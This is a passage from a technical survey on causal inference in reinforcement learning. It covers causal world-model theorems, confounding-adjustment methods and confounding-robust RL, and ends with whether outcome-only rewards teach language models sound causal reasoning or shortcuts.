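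Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. The procedure had to infer which variable was the cause from the agent's decisions alone. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, it was right in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. However, Richens and Everitt simulated the agents by computing the optimal decision and picking at random whenever the other decision was also within the regret bound. The experiment therefore tests the recovery procedure and is not evidence that training on reward produces such agents.

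### Objections to the theorem

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* criticizes the assumption that the agent knows the shift. It objects that real agents have to detect changes through senses that are themselves part of the world, whereas the theorem assumes the agent receives a description of the intervention from outside. Richens and Everitt argue that this assumption makes their result stronger, because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also necessary for the harder one.

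The reply is logically sound, but it applies only to agents that achieve low regret. In the coin game with C hidden and no labels or feedback, every agent has regret of at least 0.24 somewhere, so the theorem can't show that any of them has learned much about the causal structure. An agent that infers the shift from feedback could qualify, but it would have high regret in the first few rounds of each episode, before it had enough evidence.

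Some real tasks do come with labels. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but must adapt without experimenting, which requires knowing how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

The post also disputes the term "world model". The theorem shows that someone who could query the agent about every shift could reconstruct a causal model from its answers. This is a result about the agent's behaviour, and it doesn't show that the agent has a distinct internal model or consults one when it decides. In principle, a huge lookup table of decisions for every shift would satisfy the theorem. The post also makes a smaller objection that hiding an input from the agent is not really a local intervention, because it changes the structure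 of the decision instead of the value of a variable. The proof needs this operation, so the class of shifts is somewhat broader than the name "local interventions" suggests.

For the question of what reward teaches, a more serious limit is that the theorem starts with an agent that is already robust and derives what that agent must know. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. No amount of training on records of X and Y could prepare an agent for the flip in both the confounded world and the twin world.

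They expected the result to extend to tasks in which the agent's decision affects the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove such an extension and give the example of an industrial robot that moves and transforms products. They also apply it to sequences of decisions in partly observed environments. Their recovery algorithm still queries an optimal policy, so it assumes the agent is already robust.

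The amount of robustness needed depends on the question. The full theorem requires low regret under shifts to every variable, but a single labelled flip of X is enough to distinguish the two coin worlds. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still have some causal knowledge, but less.

### Many goals in one environment

An agent might instead face many different goals in a fixed environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough goals must encode a model of its environment's transitions, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

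The agent in this theorem sees the full state of an environment with fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and its depth is the number of subgoals. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

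Here too, the proof looks for a switch. To find out how often action a in state s leads to state s′, one gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require trying the action 100 times. One requires it to lead to s′ at most k times, and the other requires more than k. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If the true probability is 0.74, a competent agent prefers "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, and it switches near k = 74. For a transition with probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

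$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.74, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the error bound is about 0.065. The bound shrinks as depth increases, even if the agent often fails. But an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state need not encode any transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy places no useful bound on them.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, agents were trained on recorded random behaviour, and the transition probabilities were then recovered from the agents' choices. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Unlike the simulation in the earlier work, this experiment used agents that had learned from data, but the data were unconfounded by design because the behaviour was random and the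 environment was fully observed.

An agent can know every transition probability and still not know which state variables cause which. Suppose the state consists of X and Y, the world draws a new pair at each step, and no action sets X. The confounded world and the twin world then have identical transition probabilities, and the same policy is best for every goal that concerns X and Y. An agent could master all of these goals without learning anything about whether X affects Y. The difference would matter only if the environment changed, as in the flip. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

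If one of the actions sets X to 1, Y follows that action with probability 0.5 in one world and 0.74 in the other, so the transition probabilities differ and a competent agent must encode the difference. The theorem therefore covers the effects of the agent's own actions but not the effects of changes it can't make itself. The protection that an agent gets from acting for itself has the same limit.

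Later work relaxes the assumptions but does not remove this limit. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The threshold is one half because an agent that chooses between the two goals by tossing a coin can achieve at least half the best possible chance of success but reveals nothing about the transition.

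Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the requirement from low regret on every goal to low average regret over a set of test goals. This is closer to what training optimises, but the goals must be chosen to test each transition. Nayebi confirms that the result generally doesn't identify causal relations between variables in the same state. It also doesn't recover counterfactuals, even from a perfect agent, just as no experiment could settle them in the twin world.

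### Relations that hold in every environment

An agent can benefit from labels during training even if it will have none when in use. Invariant prediction methods compare training environments and keep only the inputs whose relation to the outcome, Y, is the same in all of them. They do this because a shift that leaves Y's own equation alone can't change how Y depends on its direct causes, but it can change how Y relates to other variables. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) describes robust predictors as relying on the invariant parts of a structural causal model (SCM).

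The table applies the test to three training environments in the confounded world, with C visible.

| Chance that Y=1 | Ordinary | X randomised | C is 1 in 90% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| When X=1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| When C=1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The first two environments are enough to reject X as a predictor on its own and to accept C. This is a reason to drop X that average reward doesn't provide when C is hard to detect and the network already relies on X.

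Varying a false cue is enough to expose it, but confirming C as a cause requires varying C too. A cautious rule keeps only the variables that appear in every set of inputs that passes the test. With only the first two environments, the empty set also passes because Y is 1 half the time in both, so the rule identifies no cause. The third environment changes C, which rules out the empty set and leaves C as the only variable in every set that passes.

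Having many environments doesn't help if they vary in the wrong respects. If X matches C 90% of the time in every city where a company trains its agent, X passes the test in all of them. Small differences are also hard to detect. If X matches C 90% of the time in one environment and 88% in another, the chance that Y is 1 when X is 1 falls only from 0.74 to 0.728. The learner needs more than 10,000 rounds with X = 1 from each environment for this gap to be twice its standard error.

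The test can also reject a true cause. If Y matches C with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in another because Y's equation has changed, C fails the test even though it is the only cause of Y. The test is also harder to apply in reinforcement learning when the inputs are images, because no variable corresponds to C. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites work that applies invariant prediction to this case by searching for a representation of the observations that generalises across environments.

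When C is hidden, X fails the invariance test and nothing else the agent sees is informative about Y. The only invariant policies are then those that ignore X, such as guessing at random. Guessing minimises worst-case regret but earns less reward in ordinary rounds than using X would.

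## Which methods recover a causal effect despite confounding?

A learner that can't set X or change its environment must rely on records. It may still be able to compute P(Y=1|do(X=1)) if the records contain something besides X and Y, or if it can justify an assumption about the causal graph. The correct value is 0.5 in the confounded world and 0.74 in the twin world.

### Adjusting for a recorded common cause

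If the log has a column for C, the learner can use back-door adjustment. It finds the success rate of X=x separately for each value of C, then weights each rate by how common that value of C is overall:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)$$

For X=1 this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct. The reward stays the same, but the learner records one more variable and averages differently.

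Zeng and colleagues state the general condition, the back-door criterion. The recorded variables must include no effect of X, direct or indirect, and they must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. In the coin example, the only such path goes from X back to C and then to Y, and holding C fixed blocks it. As before, the log must also contain both values of X at each value of C.

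Adjustment can also fail when the log contains only an imperfect measurement of C. Suppose a sensor W matches C 90% of the time. Averaging over W instead of C gives 0.65 for X=1 and 0.35 for X=0, so about 0.29 of the false effect of 0.48 remains. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies conditioned on a proxy for the hidden variable beat policies that ignored it in three confounded bandit tasks, and concludes that even noisy proxies are enough to deconfound learning. The coin example shows that this doesn't hold in general, because a proxy can improve a policy while leaving most of the bias.

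### Following the effect through a mediator

Front-door adjustment doesn't need C. It needs a mediator M, a variable through which X affects Y:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\, P(x')$$

The coin example has no mediator, so consider a variant in which M copies X with probability 0.8 and Y is 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.3M + 0.3C. In the records, the success rate is 0.71 when X is 1 and 0.29 when X is 0. To apply the formula, the learner first estimates the effect of X on M. Nothing confounds X and M, so the learner can take this effect directly from the records: setting X to 1 raises the chance of M=1 from 0.2 to 0.8. The learner then estimates the effect of M on Y. C confounds M and Y only through X, so adjusting for X gives the correct effect, which is that M raises the chance of Y=1 from 0.35 to 0.65. Combining the two effects gives success rates of 0.59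 when X is set to 1 and 0.41 when X is set to 0, which are the true interventional values.

The criterion requires that M lie on every directed path from X to Y, that no back-door path connect X to M, and that X block every back-door path from M to Y. The first requirement is the hardest to justify. Suppose M copies X with probability 0.8 in both of the original coin worlds but affects nothing. The two worlds then produce identical records of X, M and Y, and the formula returns 0.5 for both. This is wrong in the twin world, where X affects Y, but not through M, and no amount of data would reveal the error.

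### Using something that moves X

An instrumental variable affects X but is otherwise unrelated to Y. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner may conclude from the records that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs affect ticket prices but influence sales only through the price, so the learner can use them as an instrument.

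In the coin game, suppose somebody tosses a coin Z before each round, and in a fifth of rounds X takes the value of Z instead of following its usual process. The log contains Z but doesn't show which rounds followed it. X is then 1 in 60% of rounds with Z=1 and 40% of rounds with Z=0. The effect of X is

$$\frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)}{P(X{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(X{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)}$$

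In the confounded world, Z makes no difference to Y, so the ratio is 0, which is correct. In the twin world, it is 0.096/0.2 = 0.48, which is also correct. The earlier learner with the half-followed coin had to know which rounds followed the coin, but this isn't necessary if the tosses themselves are recorded.

The instrument must be independent of the hidden causes, must change X, and must not affect Y except through X. The thesis adds a fourth assumption, that the hidden causes add the same amount to the outcome whatever the action. The drug that helps resistant patients and harms everyone else would violate it. A weak instrument also magnifies small errors. If Z shifts Y directly by 0.01, the ratio above is off by 0.05 when Z moves X by 0.2, but it would be off by 0.5 if Z moved X by only 0.02.

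When the action is continuous, such as a price, the learner looks for a function f whose average matches the outcome at every value of the instrument:

$$E[Y - f(A) \mid Z] = 0$$

Many methods solve this in two stages. They first learn how the action varies with the instrument, then fit f to the outcomes using those predicted variations.

Shao and colleagues apply this to the imitator that learns ticket prices from airline records, where operating costs disturb the prices the staff intended. They assume that a disturbance is independent of those k or more steps earlier. The history from k or more steps ago is then unrelated to the current disturbance but still helps predict the current situation, so it can serve as an instrument. Their algorithm, DML-IL, learns to generate plausible recent histories from this older history, then trains a policy to predict the expert's actions from the generated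 histories. It changes only the estimator, since the imitator never sees a reward.

Shao and colleagues trained imitators on 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, in a simulated ticket market and three robot tasks. Standard imitation earned little more than a random policy in the ticket market, even when it could use the history. An earlier instrumental method, ResiduIL, removed much of the disturbance but couldn't infer the season, which the staff knew and the imitator didn't. DML-IL came closest to the expert. Its advantage over ResiduIL in the ticket market nearly disappeared when disturbances lasted 20 steps, because history that old carries little information about the present. They acknowledge that k generally can't be verified from data and that the additive assumption is often unrealistic in healthcare.

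### Combining two imperfect measurements

The sensor W left most of the bias in place, but a second sensor can remove all of it. Proximal causal learning uses two proxies for the hidden cause. One, V, may be related to the action but must not affect the outcome. The other, W, may be related to the outcome but must not be affected by the action or by V. The learner looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies

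$$E[Y \mid X, V] = E[h(X, W) \mid X, V]$$

and then averages h(x, W) over all values of W to obtain the effect of setting X to x.

Suppose V and W each match C 90% of the time, with independent errors. Among rounds with X=1 and V=1, Y is 1 in 79.3% of cases and W is 1 in 89.0%. With X=1 and V=0, both figures are 50%. This gives two equations:

$$0.890\,h(1,1) + 0.110\,h(1,0) = 0.793$$

$$0.5\,h(1,1) + 0.5\,h(1,0) = 0.5$$

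The solution is h(1,1) = 0.875 and h(1,0) = 0.125. W is 1 in half of cases, so the average is 0.5. This is the correct effect, even though the learner never observed C.

The method works because the mix of C values varies with V among the rounds where X is 1, so we can measure how much W understates the influence of C. If the sensors share a fault, their errors are no longer independent and the answer is wrong. The proxies must also be able to distinguish every relevant value of the hidden cause, a condition statisticians call completeness. Two-valued sensors can't do this for a hidden cause with three values. Like the use of instruments, this method leaves the reward unchanged.

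### Bounds when nothing else is known

Without any of these extra variables, the learner can still calculate a range for the effect. It knows what happened in the half of the rounds where X was 1, but not what would have happened in the other half if somebody had set X to 1. In the worst case, Y would have been 0 in all of those, and in the best case 1:

$$P(X{=}1, Y{=}1) \le P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) \le P(X{=}1, Y{=}1) + P(X{=}0)$$

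$$0.37 \le P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) \le 0.87$$

This is called partial identification. The range includes both 0.5 and 0.74, as it should, because the data can't distinguish the two worlds. More data would make the endpoints more precise but wouldn't narrow the range.

For X=0, the range is 0.13 to 0.63. The two ranges overlap, as bounds of this kind always do, because the lower bound for one action is at most the share of rounds in which people took that action, and the upper bound for any other action is at least that share. Such bounds therefore can't prove on their own that one action is better.

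Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strong the confounding can be. In the version Zeng and colleagues describe, the learner sets a limit on how much the treated and untreated groups' outcomes would differ if both were treated. If the success rate in the X=0 rounds would have been within 0.1 of 0.74 under X=1, then P(Y=1|do(X=1)) lies between 0.69 and 0.79. This would exclude the confounded world, where the difference is 0.48. The conclusion depends on the limit being correct, and the limit has to come from knowledge of the subject.

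### Searching for the graph itself

All the methods so far assume at least part of the causal graph. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from patterns of independence in the data. The PC algorithm assumes no hidden common causes. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops this assumption and marks the end of an edge with a circle when the data don't determine the edge's direction.

Given only two correlated variables, X and Y, FCI connects them with an edge that has a circle at each end. The circles mean that X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or a hidden variable may cause both. FCI can't distinguish these explanations because all three produce a correlation, and with two variables there is nothing else to test.

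FCI can learn more when the data include the coin Z from the instrumental example. In the confounded world, Z is independent of Y overall but not among rounds with the same X. When X is 1, Y is 1 in 66% of rounds with Z=1 and 74% of rounds with Z=0, because if Z didn't make X equal to 1, C probably did. This pattern arises only when the arrows on both sides of X point into it, so FCI can conclude that X doesn't cause Y, although it can't tell whether Y causes X or a hidden variable causes both.

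In the twin world, Z is correlated with Y, but the correlation disappears among rounds with the same X. This pattern fits both a chain from Z through X to Y and the reverse chain. If the learner knows that nothing influences Z, only the first chain fits. A second recorded coin that independently influences X would show which chain is correct without this knowledge.

Interventions test for causation more directly. If an experimenter randomises X and its correlation with Y disappears, X has no effect on Y. Randomising Y tests whether Y affects X. If neither affects the other, the original correlation must come from a hidden cause, provided the log isn't a biased selection of rounds.

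FCI gives correct results with unlimited data, as long as no two influences cancel out. If X raised Y and a hidden cause offset this exactly, FCI would find no correlation and draw no edge. With limited data, FCI can easily miss weak dependences such as the 8-point gap above. FCI doesn't use the reward unless it is one of the recorded variables.

### Choosing what to intervene on

An agent that can intervene has to decide which variable to set. A causal bandit treats each possible intervention as an option and uses a causal graph to apply what it learns from one option to the others.

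Suppose ten independent, unconfounded switches affect the reward, and each is on half the time. The agent can turn any one switch on or off, which makes 20 possible interventions. An ordinary bandit that spreads 1,000 rounds evenly over these gets 50 results for each. If the agent instead leaves the switches alone and watches, it gets about 500 results for each, because every round shows all ten switches and, without confounding, seeing a switch on is as informative as turning it on. If one switch is on only 1% of the time, the agent will see it on in only about ten rounds, so it should save some rounds for turning that switch on itself.

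The graph can also rule out options. In the confounded world, no path leads from X to Y, so an agent that knows the graph won't waste rounds setting X. If it can set C, it will find that doing so raises the chance of success to 0.8. But if its graph wrongly shows an unconfounded edge from X to Y, it will mistake the 0.74 in its records for the effect of setting X.

Sometimes the best option is to leave a variable alone. If the agent earned a point whenever X matched C, leaving X to its usual process would earn 0.9 per round, while setting X without seeing C would earn 0.5. Forcing a choice can destroy useful information, as it did with the gamblers' inclinations in the casino. In all these cases the rule for awarding points is fixed, and the agent changes only the data it collects.

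### Learning policies from confounded logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward a new policy would earn, using logs from an old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the confounded version, in which a hidden variable at each step influences both the old policy's action and what happens next. The new policy can use only the recorded state. Standard estimates are biased when the distribution of the next state depends on whether the action was observed or imposed. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) makes the same distinction for single-step decisions.

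If the hidden variable can be recorded, back-door adjustment corrects the transition probabilities. Otherwise, an evaluator can report a range for the policy's value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a doctor whose private intuition affects treatment choices but doesn't appear in the chart. The evaluator assumes a limit on the strength of such influences and calculates the highest and lowest values the policy could have. If the range is too wide to support a decision, more data of the same kind won't help, and the evaluator needs data that resolve the confounding.

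Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the lower end of such a range to train a policy. Their Causal-DQN estimates a pessimistic value for each action x in state s:

$$Q_{low}(s,x) = p\,\big(\bar{r} + \gamma\,E[V_{low}(s')]\big) + (1-p)\,\big(a + \gamma\,V_{worst}\big)$$

Here p is the share of visits to s in which the demonstrator took action x, $V_{low}$ is the pessimistic value of the best action in a state, and γ discounts later rewards. The first part of the formula covers the visits in which the demonstrator took x, and uses the average reward $\bar{r}$ and next states s′ in the records. The second part covers the other visits, and assumes the lowest possible reward, a, and the worst possible next state, whose value is $V_{worst}$. With a single step and rewards of 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the lower bound above, which is 0.37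 for X=1 in the coin game.

They tested it on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but a mask hid parts of it from the learners. In Pong, for example, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator tends to play the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so the records make centre shots look better than they are. The table gives scores after a million training steps, with the average scaled so that random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

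| Learner | Average over 12 games | Pong | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, full screen | 1.00 | 20.8 | 5,481 |
| DQN, plays the masked game itself | 0.13 | −20.8 | 289 |
| DQN, learns from the demonstrator | 0.10 | −20.8 | 752 |
| DQN with memory, learns from the demonstrator | 0.09 | −20.4 | 486 |
| Causal-DQN, learns from the demonstrator | 1.04 | 21.0 | 7,327 |

All the learners used the same game rewards, so the difference comes from the estimator. The difference is very large, but may not be entirely due to the treatment of confounding. Causal-DQN gives low values to actions the demonstrator seldom took, which pulls it towards imitating a strong player. This also protects against overestimating actions the network has rarely seen, a separate problem in learning from others' data. The comparison includes no plain imitator and no other pessimistic method, so it can't separate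 these explanations. The DQN that played for itself also began to improve after about three million steps, which suggests that it was mainly slow to learn rather than unable to.

A pessimistic learner can also choose the wrong action. In the coin game where setting X to 1 loses 0.1 points, the pessimistic values are 0.27 for X=1 and 0.08 for X=0. The learner therefore sets X to 1, and in the confounded world it earns 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would have earned with X=0. The guarantee holds, since 0.4 is more than 0.27, but the learner still chose X=1 because of the false link.

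### Shaping the reward with causal bounds

Confounded logs can also help an agent that will go on to act for itself. Reward shaping gives such an agent extra reward for progress. In potential-based shaping, each state s has a potential φ(s), and the agent receives

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode the potentials cancel except at the start and the end, so the best policy stays the same. Good potentials help the agent find it sooner.

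Confounding can distort state values estimated from the logs, which are an obvious choice for the potential. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a robot that crosses a hallway in small or big steps. The demonstrators can sense which step will steady them when they are unstable, but the robot can't.

| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable |
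|---|---|---|
| True values for the robot | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Records of a competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Records of an incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| Causal upper bound from both sets of records | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Shaping with the incompetent demonstrator's values would penalise the robot for becoming stable. The causal upper bounds are too high, but they differ by the correct 0.5, so shaping with them rewards stability. They use the Causal-DQN formula with the best possible reward and next state instead of the worst. In the coin game, the upper bound for X=1 is 0.87. Optimistic values suit an agent that acts for itself, because experience can correct a value that is too high, but the agent may never visit a state it undervalues.

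They tested this in four grid worlds where the wind can push the agent off course. The demonstrators could sense the wind, and one took a risky route past lava only when the air was still. Shaping with values from the demonstrators' records drew the learning agent towards the lava. In the three worlds with lava, only causal shaping led the agent efficiently to the best policy. In the fourth, which had no lava, causal shaping did about as well as the other kinds.

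*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The experiments used 18 versions of six tasks, each hiding one or more inputs from the learning agent. The recorded demonstrators had seen every input. The agent learned with SAC, the algorithm from the driving tasks. The baselines were SAC without shaping, SAC with memory, and SAC with shaping from either CQL or T-REX, which both ignore confounding. CQL estimates cautious action values from the records, and T-REX infers a reward function from them. The table shows the best average score each method reached during training.

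| Task and hidden input | SAC | CQL shaping | T-REX shaping | SAC with memory | Causal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 1,344 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, all joint and torso angles | 304 | 557 | 310 | 460 | 305 |
| HalfCheetah, forward velocity | 896 | 373 | 615 | 7,939 | 1,103 |
| Walker2D, forward velocity | 3,640 | 3,766 | 2,830 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Ant, forward velocity | 3,084 | 2,792 | 2,830 | 994 | 3,389 |
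| Robot hand opening a door, arm angle | 1,472 | 415 | 1,659 | −27 | 1,725 |
| Mean of all 18 versions (SAC = 1) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Median of all 18 versions (SAC = 1) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Causal shaping had the highest score in 8 of the 18 versions and beat plain SAC in 15, though often by much less than the variation between training runs. SAC with memory had the highest mean because of a few very large gains, but it did worse than plain SAC in more than half of the versions. It can succeed because an agent that remembers earlier positions can work out a hidden velocity, which removes the source of the confounding. When the hidden input was essential and the agent couldn't recover it, as when all the Hopper's angles were hidden, no method did well.

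The theoretical guarantees are weaker here than in the grid worlds. Juliani and colleagues replace the exact probabilities and the search over all states with approximations, so the learned potentials may not be true upper bounds. They also list a discount factor of 1 for the shaping term and 0.99 for the learner. With these values, the potentials don't cancel exactly, which leaves a bonus for staying in states with high potential.

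Of the methods in this section, only shaping changes the reward the agent receives, and in its exact form it leaves the best policy unchanged. Shaping can therefore help an agent find that policy sooner, but it can't stop the agent from relying on a confounded cue that is useful in training. The learner that sees X and guesses Y would still do best by guessing X, whatever potentials were chosen.

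## What do language models learn from rewards on final answers?

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a causal question. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks only the final answer, and the training algorithm makes responses with accepted answers more likely. A response that reaches the right answer by treating an intervention as an observation therefore gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly.

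### Equal rewards for unequal reasoning

Write q for the problem, τ for the reasoning and a for the answer. The basic policy-gradient rule changes the model's weights in the direction

$$\nabla J = E\big[\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau, a \mid q) \,\big]$$

where J is the average reward and π is the probability that the model writes the whole response. A response is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log probability is the sum of theirs. An accepted answer therefore makes every token before it more likely, including any that express a false assumption. The reasoning τ doesn't appear in the reward, so two responses with the same answer get the same weight however they reached it.

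GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose the problem is to find P(Y=1|do(X=1)) in one of the two coin worlds. The model can either delete any arrow into X before calculating (the intervention method) or condition on X=1 as if it had only been observed (the observation method).

In the twin world, both methods give the correct answer of 0.74. Suppose the model writes four responses with each method and makes an arithmetic slip in one response per method. The average reward is 0.75, so each correct response is 0.25 above average and each wrong one is 0.75 below. These differences add up to zero for each method, so the update discourages slips but favours neither method.

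### Why sound reasoning can still spread

In the confounded world, the correct answer is 0.5, and the observation method still gives 0.74. Three of the eight responses now earn a point, for an average of 0.375. The differences from this average add up to +1.5 for the intervention method and −1.5 for the observation method, so the update favours the intervention method.

More generally, let s be the share of responses that use the intervention method, and suppose a single adjustable number z controls it, with s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the intervention method is right with probability $p_{int}$ across the training problems and the observation method with probability $p_{obs}$, then

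$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = s(1-s)\,(p_{int} - p_{obs})$$

Sound reasoning becomes more common whenever it gives the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. This is a good reply to the equal-reward argument, but it assumes that a preference learned on one problem carries over to others. A model that can recognise the problems where the methods disagree might use the intervention method only on those and the observation method elsewhere, without losing any reward in training.

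The reply also fails if the shortcut is right as often as sound reasoning, because the slope is then zero and reward does not push the model from one method to the other. If the shortcut is right more often, training favours it. Suppose sound reasoning takes ten steps, a shortcut takes two, and the model performs each step correctly 98% of the time. Sound reasoning is then right on about 82% of problems. The shortcut is right on 96% of the problems where its assumption is harmless, so it earns more reward unless its assumption matters in at least 15% of problems.

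### The argument for collapse onto shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, build a theory on the case where a shortcut is good enough. They distinguish a causal feature C, such as the logical structure of a problem, from a shortcut feature S, such as a telltale phrase. They assume that S is much easier to learn than C and that, on the training problems, the reward R is independent of C once S is known:

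$$R \perp C \mid S$$

They conclude that training on outcomes pushes the model towards a representation that contains no information about C beyond what is in S. They call this "reward-induced manifold collapse".

The independence assumption excludes most confounded cues. In the coin game with C visible, X is the shortcut. When X is 1, guessing 1 succeeds 80% of the time if C is 1 and 20% if C is 0, so the reward depends on C even when X is known. The assumption would hold if X always matched C.

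Even in that case, the proof shows only that a representation built from S alone can earn nearly full reward. By construction, such a representation contains no further information about C. The claim that training collapses to this representation rests on the assumption that S is easier to learn. But Chen and colleagues define ease of learning for a network with random initial weights, whereas RLVR starts from a pretrained model. If that model already uses C and earns full reward, switching to S would not increase its reward.

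The paper's second theorem gives a lower limit for the error outside training. If the shortcut works on a share η of the new problems and the average error on the others is at least δ, the overall error is at least (1 − η)δ, however many training problems there were. This limit follows from the theorem's assumption that the model uses only the shortcut. The practical lesson is still correct, because a million more rounds in which X matches C would not teach a model to use C instead of X.

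To test the theory, Chen and colleagues took 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems. They had another language model rewrite the problems with altered rules, such as performing addition before multiplication, and kept the 472 that were solvable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models with outcome-level training. The last column shows results for models that received rewards on individual steps.

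| Model | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Altered rules, step-level training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0 | 38.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2 | 43.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4 | 22.0 | 36.8 |

The drop under altered rules is large, but the experiment doesn't show that outcome reward caused it. Chen and colleagues define the shortcut as the ordinary rules that the model memorised in pretraining, and they give no scores for the models before reward training, when the drop may have been just as large. They also don't describe how they trained the models in the comparison, so other differences in training could explain the advantage in the last column.

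The ordinary order of operations is the correct rule for every normal problem, and no hidden cause makes it appear correct, so it isn't a spurious link either. The test measures whether a model can set aside a correct rule when told to, which is useful but different from avoiding confounded cues.

Chen and colleagues also argue that scale makes the problem worse, because the drop in accuracy grew from 29.9 points in the 3B model to 35.6 in the 7B model (3B means three billion parameters, or adjustable weights). But the larger model was more accurate under both sets of rules, and both models kept about 55% of their original accuracy, so the larger drop mostly reflects a higher starting point.

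The researchers also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify information in a network's internal activity. In test items where a symbol such as "+" stood for a different operation, the probes could identify the symbol in the outcome-trained models but could barely identify the operation it stood for. This fits the idea of collapse. But the 7B model solved 44% of the problems with altered rules, which it could hardly have done without some information about those rules. It may store that information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

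### Why simple examples matter

A sound method must also succeed often enough at the start for training to reinforce it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a puzzle about two chains of n points each. The problem lists all the links in both chains and names a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write other points first, and its response ends when it writes the last point of either chain. It receives a reward of 1 if that point is correct and 0 otherwise.

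They prove that, given a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably solve the puzzle in one step when the chains are long enough. If the model can write intermediate points, one layer is enough. It can then earn almost full reward either by walking directly along the correct chain or by wandering back and forth on it for any number of steps before reaching the end.

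Training nevertheless leads to the direct walk, as long as some training problems start near the end of a chain. If c is the share of such problems, the chance that each step goes forward reaches at least 1 − ε after a training time proportional to at most

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The learned walk then works from any starting point, even one further from the end than any in training. But if every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

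A simplified calculation gives the reason. Suppose the model steps forward with probability p and otherwise jumps to a place from which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it starts k steps from the end, it succeeds with probability

$$0.5 + 0.5\,p^k$$

and the slope with respect to p is $0.5\,k\,p^{k-1}$. With p = 0.9, the slope is about 1.2 for a start three steps away, 0.14 for 50 steps, and less than one ten-millionth for 200 steps. On a long problem, the model almost certainly jumps at some point, so a slightly better habit of stepping forward hardly affects the reward. On a short problem it makes a visible difference, and the model uses the same habit on long ones.

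The preference for the direct walk also fits the earlier formula. Each backward step lengthens the walk and gives the model more chances to switch chains, so the direct walk is right more often. Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that the model starts with some chance of switching and a slight preference for going forward. Without the first condition, they note, the model might already be close to a solution when training begins. A model that wandered but never left the correct chain would already earn full reward, so there would be no wrong answers for outcome reward to correct.

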